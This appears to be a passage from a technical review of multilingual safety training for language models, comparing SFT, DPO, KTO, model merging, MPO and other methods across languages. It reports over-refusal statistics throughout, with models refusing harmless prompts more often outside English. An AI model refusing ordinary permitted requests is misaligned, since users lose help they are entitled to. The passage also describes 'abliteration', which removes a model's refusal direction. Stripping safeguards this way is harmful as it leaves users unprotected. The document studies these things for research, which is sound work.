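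They compared SFT and DPO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. They had pairs only for the unsafe prompts, so DPO used only those, while KTO normally used both safe and unsafe prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
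| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last row suggests that DPO's severe over-refusal here was mainly due to the data. When Lim and colleagues removed the safe prompts from KTO's data too, KTO caused even more over-refusal than DPO did after SFT. This agrees with the experiments on matched harmless prompts, which showed that models need to be trained on requests they should answer.

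The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the table shows that SFT followed by KTO reduced toxic answers by about 83%. The toxic and refused shares add up to more than 100%, so the classifiers must have counted at least 8% of this model's answers as both, perhaps because some refusals repeat the offensive words. The true reduction may therefore be larger than 83%.

The training also reduced toxic answers on ToxiGen, a general English test about 13 minority groups, from 19.5% to 5.9%. This is similar to the transfer from local to global harm in the Aya experiment. Average scores on a set of general benchmarks fell by 2.9% after SFT, with or without KTO afterward, and rose by 2.1% after KTO alone. Lim and colleagues did not report these scores for DPO.

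Neither this study nor IndoSafety compared its local data with the same amount of translated English data. They show that local data can make a model much safer with little loss in benchmark performance, but they don't show that it works better than translated data, which is cheaper.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

A developer can apply one standard everywhere or adapt the standard to local law and norms. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from Cohere's research lab, argues for local input. Five of its six authors also worked on the Aya study. They write that safety work "should not be monolithic or monolingual" and that people with experience of different languages and cultures should help create the data. They also write that most current models reflect English-speaking and mainly North American sources. A standard that looks universal to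 its developers may therefore be their own local standard.

IndoSafety goes further by including Indonesian political and social norms in its rules. Under these rules, a model should refuse to argue for a region's separation from Indonesia. It should not present supernatural claims as scientifically proven, and it should explain that disputed historical events have several interpretations. Following local norms can therefore mean giving a different answer rather than refusing.

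The case for a common standard draws on the idea that harmful acts are similar everywhere. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that systems that moderate online content should look at what the sender of a message is doing, such as asking a child to keep a secret or pressing someone for money. People do these things in every language, though the words differ.

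Judging whether text is harmful by its words alone often fails. In one published test that Sabadin and colleagues discuss, four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

A local standard could reproduce a majority's prejudice and leave a minority unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study that suggests this risk, though it concerned individual annotators rather than national standards. Annotators with more racist views tended to see less toxicity in language that attacks Black people.

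These positions are compatible for many harms. Sabadin and colleagues also want native speakers to help build the tests, because recognising what a message does requires knowing the dialect and the community. They claim that behaviour is a more stable target across languages, but this is still a hypothesis, and they say the datasets needed to test it don't exist yet.

Disagreement is harder to resolve when people understand a request in the same way but differ on whether it is harmful. For example, people in Jakarta and Edinburgh would understand a plea for regional independence in much the same way, but IndoSafety treats it as harmful. Local knowledge can explain why, but it is not enough to justify a developer adopting that rule.

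### How the standard changes over-refusal

The choice of standard can change a model's scores even if its answers stay the same. A hypothetical test has 100 prompts that everyone considers harmful, 90 that everyone considers harmless, and 10 that ask for peaceful arguments for a region's independence. Two models handle the first 190 prompts perfectly, but one refuses the last 10 and the other answers them.

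| Model | Scores if the ten prompts count as harmless | Scores if the ten prompts count as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the ten | 0% harmful answers, 10% over-refusal | 0% harmful answers, 0% over-refusal |
| Answers the ten | 0% harmful answers, 0% over-refusal | 9% harmful answers, 0% over-refusal |

Each model is perfect under one standard and flawed under the other, so over-refusal rates from different countries are comparable only if the tests use the same standard for which requests are harmful.

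Local standards are also hard to teach with a training mix that developers divide by language. Spanish, Arabic and English are each spoken in many countries with different laws, so the language of a question about marijuana doesn't reveal which law applies. To follow local law, the model would need the user's location, and the training data would need different answers to the same question for different places.

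Cross-lingual transfer could make this worse. When Sailor2 learned from formal Indonesian examples, it became safer in Javanese and Sundanese too. This is useful for harms that all these communities recognise, but a local rule might also spread and cause over-refusal elsewhere. A model that learned not to argue for separatism in Indonesia might also refuse to set out the case for Scottish independence. Azmi and colleagues did not test for this. A simple test would be to ask the same question about both places in several languages and compare the refusals.

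## Alternatives to one mixed dataset: merging models and training for consistency across languages

A developer who trains on one mixed dataset has to choose the share of safety data and the mix of languages before training starts, and changing either one later means training again. Model merging postpones part of that choice. The developer trains one copy of a model on safety data and another on general data, then combines their weights. Some newer training methods address a different problem, the need for good safety examples in every language, by using the model's behaviour in English, or in another language where it is already safe, as a guide for the rest.

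### How merging works

Merging works best when the models started as copies of the same model, because each weight then plays a similar role in all of them. The simplest method is linear averaging:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that model's share in the merge. Suppose the safety model has a share of 0.3 and the general model 0.7. A weight that is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second becomes 0.22.

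Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) normally merges two models at a time, treating each model's weights as a vector. The average of two vectors of equal length that point in different directions is shorter than either of them. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. SLERP preserves the length by following the arc between the vectors instead of the straight line.

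TIES looks at how far each model has moved from the shared starting point. It throws away the small changes. Where the models moved a weight in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change, then averages only the changes that agree with it. A made-up example with three weights shows the difference from linear averaging:

| Weight | Change in safety model | Change in general model | Linear average | TIES |
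|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| B | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| C | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.005 | 0 |

On weight B, linear averaging with the general model cancels most of what the safety model learned, while TIES keeps it. DARE-TIES first deletes a random portion of each model's changes, so that fewer collide, and scales up the rest to compensate. It then applies TIES.

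### Merging compared with mixing

In their 2024 follow-up study, Aakanksha and colleagues merged a model trained only on general data (the 0% mix) with one trained only on safety data (the 100% mix). They did this once with the SFT versions and once with the DPO versions. The table gives the percentage reduction in harmful answers and the win rate against the base model. An asterisk marks the options on the Pareto frontier for each training method.

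| Option | SFT: harm reduction | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% mix | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% mix | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% mix | 64.4%* | 64.8%* | 68.2%* | 75.0%* |
| Linear merge | 49.1%* | 76.0%* | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2%* | 72.6%* | 57.8%* | 78.0%* |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9%* | 78.5%* |

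The paper concludes that merging outperforms mixing, which is true against its baseline, the 15% mix. But that mix is on neither the SFT nor the DPO frontier. Under SFT, the SLERP merge beats it on both measures. Under DPO, all three options on the frontier beat it on both measures, including the 100% mix, which involves no merging.

The DPO results look quite different when the baseline is the 100% mix instead of the 15% mix. SLERP gains 3.0 points in win rate but loses 10.4 points of harm reduction. TIES, which the paper highlights for reducing harm the most, is worse than the 100% mix on both measures. Aakanksha and colleagues reasonably chose the 15% mix because it resembles what developers deploy, but a developer deciding whether to merge still needs to know that one of the two original models was safer than any of the merged ones.

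The case for merging is stronger under SFT, where SLERP's win rate is 5.2 points above the 15% mix and 7.8 points above the 100% mix. The merged models also scored above the average of the two models they combined, whose win rates were 70.0% and 64.8%, with the linear merge reaching 76.0%.

Some of the other gaps may be noise. Under DPO, the two merges are on the frontier only because their win rates are 3.0 and 3.5 points higher than the 100% mix's, and chance alone could produce differences of that size. Under SFT, SLERP's advantage in harm reduction over the 15% mix is even smaller: about 13.1% of its answers are harmful, compared with about 13.6% for the mix.

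The comparison also favoured merging in two ways. The merged models drew on about 60,000 general examples, twice as many as the 15% mix contained. For each merging method, the researchers also tried five settings to find the best contribution from each model, but they tested the mixes at only three widely spaced shares. They don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose the settings. If they used the test prompts, the merged models' scores are somewhat too high.

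The comparison does not include over-refusal. If the 15% mix refused fewer harmless requests than the merged models, adding over-refusal as a third measure would put the mix back on the frontier. The study also did not repeat the translation test on which the 15% mix had done badly, so it is unclear whether merging would have avoided that loss.

### Results by language and the timing of the merge

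Merging under DPO helped most in the languages where the 15% mix had worked least well. These are the reductions in harmful answers:

| Language | 15% mix | SLERP merge | 100% mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Russian | 58.1% | 62.9% | 77.9% |
| Arabic | 57.9% | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| Spanish | 54.9% | 49.6% | 67.0% |
| Hindi | 42.7% | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| French | 42.2% | 55.4% | 62.4% |

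In English, all four merging methods reduced harm less than the 15% mix did, and the linear merge reduced it least, by 33.4%. A developer who cares most about the weakest language would prefer SLERP to the 15% mix, and the 100% mix to both.

The timing of the merge also matters. Merging the SFT models with SLERP and then applying DPO reduced harm by 61.2%, with a win rate of 74.0%. Applying DPO to each model before merging reduced harm by 57.8%, with a win rate of 78.0%. Merging first was therefore safer, though the 100% mix under DPO again did better than merging first on both measures.

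Merging is useful in practice mainly because a developer can adjust the balance without retraining. When Aakanksha and colleagues tried this with linear merging, giving the safety model a larger share reduced harm further but lowered the win rate. They also write that a share of 0.3 was enough to reduce harm more than the 15% mix did. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which the linear merge reduced harm less than the 15% mix under both training methods.

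### Merging single-language models

Merging can also combine models trained on different languages. Aakanksha and colleagues trained six models with SFT, each on a 15% mix in one language, and merged them with TIES. Compared with one model trained on all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and had a win rate up to 3.8 points higher. If this holds more widely, a developer could add a language by training one new model and merging again, without changing the data for the others.

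Merging may work less well as the number of languages grows. A merge of only the English, French and Spanish models beat the six-language merge by about 2 points on safety and 6 points on win rate. The researchers see this as evidence that languages interfere with one another. But these three languages are also closely related and have plenty of training text, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

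### Why a few examples per language might be enough

Merging still needs a full set of safety examples in each language, but research on how models represent harm suggests that far fewer could be enough. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in higher-resource languages, twice the rate in low-resource ones. The researchers used the higher-resource languages to learn a harmfulness score from the models' internal states, then applied it to 23 languages. In most of them, including languages in which the model usually failed to refuse, a random harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range in which models refuse. One or two labelled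 examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were often enough to make a classifier based on the score more accurate in a new language. If a model already recognises harm, training only has to connect that recognition to a refusal, which should take less data than teaching it what harm is. This explanation remains unsettled because it conflicts with the evidence that harmful prompts in these languages only weakly activate a model's safety patterns.

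### MPO: matching the preference for safe answers in English

Multilingual reward gap optimization, or MPO, trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as it does in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure that preference with a quantity they call the reward gap:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

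Here $y_w$ is a safe answer to the harmful prompt $x$, $y_l$ is an unsafe one, and $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, and each added token usually lowers the probability of the whole answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap over 100 prompts was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means that a typical token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times as likely as a typical token in the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. The model failed to refuse 9% of the prompts in English and 57% in Swahili.

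The training then has four steps:

1. The model writes a refusal to each of 100 harmful English prompts, and the researchers pair it with an unsafe answer from a public dataset.
2. Google Translate turns the prompts and both answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which makes 700 pairs in all.
3. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the reward gap for each English pair.
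4. Training moves the gap for each translated pair toward the gap for its English original, while keeping the model's internal states for the English prompts close to what they were.

The loss has one term for each half of the last step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\text{RG}_t - \text{RG}_d\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h_d - h_d^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

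The subscript $t$ stands for the target language and $d$ for the dominant one, usually English. $h_d$ is the model's internal state at the end of the English prompt, $h_d^{\text{ref}}$ is the same state in the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor between 1 and 1.5 in these runs. The DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows, but MPO has a finite target, which should stop the model from changing more than necessary.

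Zhao and colleagues compared MPO with SFT and eight preference methods, all trained on the same 700 pairs. The table shows the average failure rate on MultiJail in six languages. This rate counts both harmful and irrelevant answers as failures, so it is not directly comparable with the harmful-answer rates in earlier sections.

| Model | Before training | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
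| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 36.0% | 30.3% |

MPO had the lowest average for all three models. Qwen's failure rate stayed by far the highest because it often gives irrelevant answers in Bengali and Swahili, and improving its preference between two answers can't fix its poor grasp of those languages. Qwen is strong in both English and Chinese, and Chinese was a better guide for it than English, which left a failure rate of 35.6%.

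General performance changed little. Averaged over the six target languages, Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge exam went from 45.4% to 44.7%, and Gemma's stayed at about 56%. Llama's mathematics score outside English rose from 40.1% to 44.7%, almost entirely because of Swahili, but SFT on the same data produced an equally large rise there. DPO preserved knowledge scores about as well as MPO did, so MPO's advantage was in safety. Zhao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and all their training prompts were harmful.

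One of the paper's own checks raises doubts about why MPO works. The researchers replaced each pair's separate English target with one number for all pairs. With the English average of 1.58 as the target, Llama's failure rate was 5.1%, slightly lower than with MPO. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, was 5.17, the same as before training and close to MPO's 5.25. The paper describes the benefit of this fixed target as limited, but its figures contradict that. A target of 2.0 cut failures to 2.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.47. Choosing a moderate target may therefore matter more than matching English on each prompt.

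Gains from every method levelled off as the training data grew from 100 to 400 pairs per language, and some of the older methods got worse. MPO still outperformed the other methods when the data came from weaker translation systems, which suggests that it is robust to poor translations.

### A loss that brings translations together inside the model

MPO needs translated answers as well as translated prompts. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do without the translated answers. They train on English answers with an ordinary method such as DPO and add a second loss that uses only the prompts, in ten languages.

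For each prompt, the model reads all ten versions, and the researchers take its internal state at the last token of each one. A small extra layer converts each state into a list of numbers, an arrow scaled to length 1. If the model represents the ten versions alike, the ten arrows lie along the same line. To measure how close they are to this, the method places them side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$, which show how much of the content lies along each of several independent directions. The consistency loss for one prompt is:

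$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss pulls the arrows together. With two languages, arrows at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Identical arrows have singular values of 1.41 and 0, which brings the loss almost to zero at the recommended temperature of 0.2. The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency term.

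Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,835 English preference pairs and tested it on 180 harmful prompts per language. The table also shows variants with worse translations and a stricter loss that compares every pair of languages directly. The knowledge test covers 14 languages other than English.

| Training | Safe answers, average of 10 languages | Multilingual knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
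| None | 59.6% | 55.2% |
| DPO in English | 66.4% | 54.6% |
| DPO and consistency loss | 95.9% | 52.7% |
| Same, weaker translation system | 96.8% | 47.8% |
| Same, deliberately damaged translations | 96.6% | 45.8% |
| Stricter pairwise loss | 98.1% | 45.9% |

English DPO alone hardly helped in the weakest languages. In Swahili, it raised the share of safe answers from 6.1% to 7.2%. Adding the consistency loss raised that share to 92.8% in Swahili and to at least 91% in every language. In five languages outside the training data, the harmful-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with DPO alone and to 0.5% with the consistency loss.

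Every version in the table scored about 76% on an English knowledge exam, the same as before training, but multilingual scores fell. The drop was only 0.6 points after English DPO alone, but between 2.5 and 9.3 points in the versions with an added loss. Bad translations damaged knowledge but not safety, so a developer who checked only the safety results would miss the problem. Gemma 2 9B's multilingual score instead rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, which Bu and colleagues attribute to its stronger multilingual representations. They also found that applying the loss to Qwen's middle-to-late layers instead of its last layer preserved more knowledge but made the model less safe.

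The high safety scores in low-resource languages may partly reflect confusion. Bu and colleagues note that the trained model often answers in English when prompted in these languages, and that it sometimes blocks a request because of uncertainty about its meaning. In one of their examples, the model responds in English to a harmful Swahili question, noting that the question seems to be in Swahili and asking the user to rephrase it. This reply is safe, but a Swahili speaker with an ordinary question might get the same one. The paper has no over-refusal test to show how often this happens.

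### Pathway-targeted alignment

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep a conventional loss but restrict which weights it can change. They first look for neurons that contribute to refusals of harmful prompts but not to answers to ordinary ones, then for links between such neurons in neighbouring layers. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway. Languages in which the model was already safer shared more of their pathway with English. Finally, they run SFT on English refusals and their translations, updating only the weights on the English pathway, which make up between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model.

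On MultiJail in five languages, the average failure rate fell from 12.3% to 2.3% for Gemma 2 9B and from 34.9% to 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this improvement came from the data and not from the choice of weights. A second test, averaged over more languages, shows how much the choice mattered:

| Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 9.0% |
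| All weights | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Safety pathway | 2.5% | 5.0% |

LoRA is a common technique that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. It matched the pathway method on Gemma and came close on Llama, without searching for pathways. In Llama, even randomly chosen pathways removed most of the failures.

The stronger reason to use the pathway method is that it barely changes general performance. Llama's multilingual mathematics score went from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its knowledge score from 51.9% to 51.4%. LoRA caused noticeable losses on these tests, and training all the weights caused larger ones.

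Miao and colleagues also tested for over-refusal, using XSTest. The models' refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3 8B. They describe these rates as comparable to the original models', although Qwen3's more than tripled. XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure over-refusal in the languages the training was meant to protect. On multilingual exam questions, refusals stayed below 0.6%, but few exam questions resemble harmful requests.

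This method still uses translated safety data, which lowered failure rates on MultiJail more than English data alone. Gemma's failure rate was 2.3% with the translations and 3.9% without them. Qwen3's was 8.3% with them and 23.4% without them. The 23.4% is higher than Qwen3's starting rate of 15.2%, although the paper's tables give inconsistent starting rates for that model. Leaving out only the language being tested had a smaller effect. In five such runs on Gemma, the average failure rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

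### Why the published scores are hard to compare

The three methods can't be reliably ranked by their MultiJail scores because the papers count failures differently. Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B failed on 98.1% of the Swahili prompts according to Zhao and colleagues and 30.8% according to Bu and colleagues. The first figure counts irrelevant answers as failures and the second apparently doesn't, which would mean that about two thirds of the model's Swahili answers were irrelevant.

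The same problem affects the only attempt in these papers to rerun a rival method, in which Bu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with MPO on their own data. Only 0.3% of the retrained model's Swahili answers counted as harmful on MultiJail, but only 4.4% counted as safe on their other test, where a judge model scored answers from 0 to 10. Most likely, the model was producing mostly nonsense, which did not count as harmful on MultiJail but scored poorly on the other test.

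Miao and colleagues did not rerun MPO. The MPO figures in their comparison are identical to those Zhao and colleagues had published, which came from different training data. The lower failure rates that Miao and colleagues report could therefore come from the data as easily as from the method. A fair comparison would use the same training prompts for every method, sort the answers into harmful, safe and irrelevant, and record the language of each answer. It would also include harmless prompts in Swahili and Bengali, to detect models that refuse any prompt they don't understand.

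## Tests of released models across languages

The experiments so far changed a model's training and measured the result. Tests of released models show how a finished model behaves in each language, but not which part of its training data caused that behavior. If a model refuses twice as many harmless questions in Thai as in English, its Thai safety data may contain too many refusals. Alternatively, it may have had no Thai safety data, or it may handle Thai poorly because its pretraining data contained little of it. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right because developers keep most of their safety data private.

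The tests also cover some languages far better than others. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviews 43 multilingual safety studies from 2021 to mid-2025. Their datasets cover 111 languages, but only 7.7% of the datasets include a language with virtually no digital text. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each.

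### What safety training costs in each language

A model may give worse answers in Thai than in English simply because it is worse at Thai. To remove this effect, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared each of four popular open models with a copy of itself that had largely stopped refusing. Another developer had made the copies by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to remove its refusal direction. This involves no further training, so it should leave most of the model's other abilities intact.

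Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound harmful, 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and a harder subset of OR-Bench. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful, with instructions to give no credit for refusing. Yoon and colleagues define the Safety Cost in a language $L$ as the probability that the altered copy wins:

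$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

Here $M_{\text{aligned}}$ is the released model, $M_{\text{unaligned}}$ is the copy without refusals, and $\succ$ means the judge rates the first answer as more helpful than the second. A cost of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful on average. The table gives averages over the three sets of prompts, calculated from the published figures. Qwen3 ran without its step-by-step "thinking" mode.

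| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 43.8% | 45.0% |

In 13 of the 20 comparisons with English, the other language had the higher cost. On average, the cost was higher in the other languages by 19.3 points for Gemma, 10.9 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Llama, but for Qwen3 it was 10.3 points higher in English. Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but this is true of only two of the four models.

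The name "Safety Cost" can also mislead, because most of the figures are below 50%, meaning the judge usually preferred the released model, even with sensitive prompts. One likely reason is that removing the refusals slightly damaged the copies. Gemma's copy scored 2.5 points lower than the original on ordinary tasks in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the other five languages. The absolute figures are therefore a poor measure of how much safety training worsens a model's answers, and the differences between languages are more informative. Damage to the copy can't explain Gemma's gap, because the copy lost more ability outside English and should have won less often there.

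Llama's gap may be small partly because safety training was not fully removed from its copy. That copy gave unsafe answers to only 30–35% of harmful prompts, compared with 60–85% for the other three copies. If it kept much of its safety training, comparing it with the original would underestimate, in every language, how much safety training lowers general performance.

Further checks mostly supported the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, Gemma's gap shrank to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's to 8.0, so the judge's bias toward longer answers explains less than a third of either gap. On 300 ordinary prompts that should not trigger safety behaviour, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared and Gemma's fell to 6.2 points. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each rated about 100 pairs, and they agreed with the judge on 88–93% of the pairs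 where both picked a winner.

Yoon and colleagues also describe a "double penalty", in which speakers of some languages get both less helpful answers and weaker protection from harmful ones. Protection differed little between languages in Gemma, the model whose loss of helpfulness varied most between them. The released Gemma's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts was 78.4 percentage points lower than its copy's in English and 76.2 to 79.1 points lower in the other languages.

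### Less detail without a refusal

Over-refusal accounts for much of the gap between English and the other languages on the hardest prompts. On the harder subset of OR-Bench, Gemma refused 22% of prompts in English and 33–53% in the other five languages. On the main OR-Bench set, it refused 1% in English and 5–8% in the other languages, but its Safety Cost on the same prompts rose by at least 17 points, from 7.5% in English to 24–33%. Because refusals rose by at most seven points, most of that increase must come from answers that complied with the request but were less helpful.

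An over-refusal test would not detect this, because it counts any real answer as a success. In one published example, a user asks how to check that security cameras work. Qwen2.5 lists ten steps and its copy lists 14, including testing the connected alarms and any cameras that can turn and zoom. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. But there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model leave out such harmless steps, so this single pair may only show ordinary variation between answers.

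Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 categorize the judge's explanations to find out what made one answer better when both versions complied. The most common reasons were practical information and broader coverage, followed by accuracy and clarity. They conclude that safety training suppresses detail and factual precision. However, they don't mention limiting this analysis to the pairs that the copy won, so the categories may mostly reflect what the judge values in any answer.

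### Matched runs with English-only safety data

To check their results without abliteration, Yoon and colleagues trained two models themselves, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both were trained on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. One model's data also included 20,000 more ordinary instructions, while the other's included 20,000 English safety examples, a quarter of its total. The safety data follows the recipe used for OLMo 3, an open model, and combines harmful prompts and jailbreaks with examples of when to comply and when not to.

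This time English had the highest cost, at 57.9%. The cost in the other four languages averaged 41.6%, with 41.5% in Chinese, 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the small models often produced garbled text in it. The released Qwen3-32B has a similar pattern except in Chinese, where its cost is almost as high as in English. Yoon and colleagues suggest that its developers gave it much more safety training in Chinese.

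The researchers' explanation for the small loss of helpfulness in other languages is that safety training in English did not carry over to them. A model that hasn't learned to be cautious in Thai won't be overcautious in Thai either, so Thai speakers get helpful answers but weaker protection. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The released Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, so its safeguards seem to have worked in all of them. The researchers don't report harmful-answer rates for the two models they trained, which would have tested the explanation directly.

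The explanation also implies that if the English safety data had no effect in Thai, the judge should have found the two models about equally helpful, each with a win rate close to 50%. The model without the safety data had a win rate of only 39.5%, even though it had seen more Thai. The safety data may have contained fuller or better-written answers than the instructions it replaced, which may have improved the safety-trained model's answers in every language. In English, the added caution would then have outweighed the improvement.

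These runs are the only part of the study in which the researchers controlled the training data. Yoon and colleagues argue that safety training has worse side effects outside English largely because it is designed mainly around English. But when they used safety data only in English, the side effects were worse for English speakers. English-only safety data is therefore not enough to explain the gaps in Gemma and Qwen2.5. Those models may have learned to refuse in many languages without learning to tell harmful from harmless requests equally well in each, as happened when Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo. However, the matched runs cover only one small model, with one run per mix and 300 prompts per language.

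### Eight open models on two tests

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight released models on both parts of MSafeTemp, which consists of short, direct HarmBench requests and longer, more deceptive WildGuard prompts. The table gives average rates for the translated harmful prompts and for the matched harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Over-refusal, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildGuard | Over-refusal, WildGuard |
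|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 13.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 5.3% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B-Instruct | 13.0% | 5.3% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% | 2.8% | 29.6% |

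GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers on either test, but its over-refusal was even worse on WildGuard than on HarmBench. Qwen3.5-27B was just as safe with far fewer refusals, so a model can be this safe without over-refusing so much. The judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-OSS, which may have biased the results in GPT-OSS's favor.

Qwen3.5 looks close to ideal on HarmBench, but it refused 17% of the harmless prompts on WildGuard. Those prompts keep the elaborate, suspicious wording of the harmful ones, and Qwen3.5 seems to react to that wording. It also refused 31% of harmless HarmBench requests when the researchers put them inside jailbreaks. A developer who tested only short, direct questions would miss these refusals. Some of them may be reasonable, though, since human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels.

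Which models are on the Pareto frontier also depends on the test. On WildGuard, Olmo joins Qwen3.5 and Gemma on the frontier because it had the lowest over-refusal rate, although it gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the prompts.

Apertus-70B refused about half as many harmless HarmBench prompts as Apertus-8B but gave harmful answers more often. The newer Apertus-v1.5-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than Apertus-8B but refused more than twice as many harmless prompts on both tests.

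Llama gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the original English HarmBench prompts but 5.3% of the translated ones, so English was not always the safest language. On WildGuard, however, Olmo, Gemma and the two older Apertus models gave harmful answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often to translated prompts as to English ones.

Small tests can miss many of these failures. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate that a test that fills each template only once would miss about half the templates that can get a harmful answer.

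### Ten models in twelve South Asian languages

Some models refuse harmless prompts much more often in particular languages. For Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, researchers wrote 500 English prompts about issues such as caste, religion and health rumours in South Asia. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Ten models answered all 6,000 translations, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into four categories. These are the results for six of the models, over harmful and harmless prompts together:

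| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
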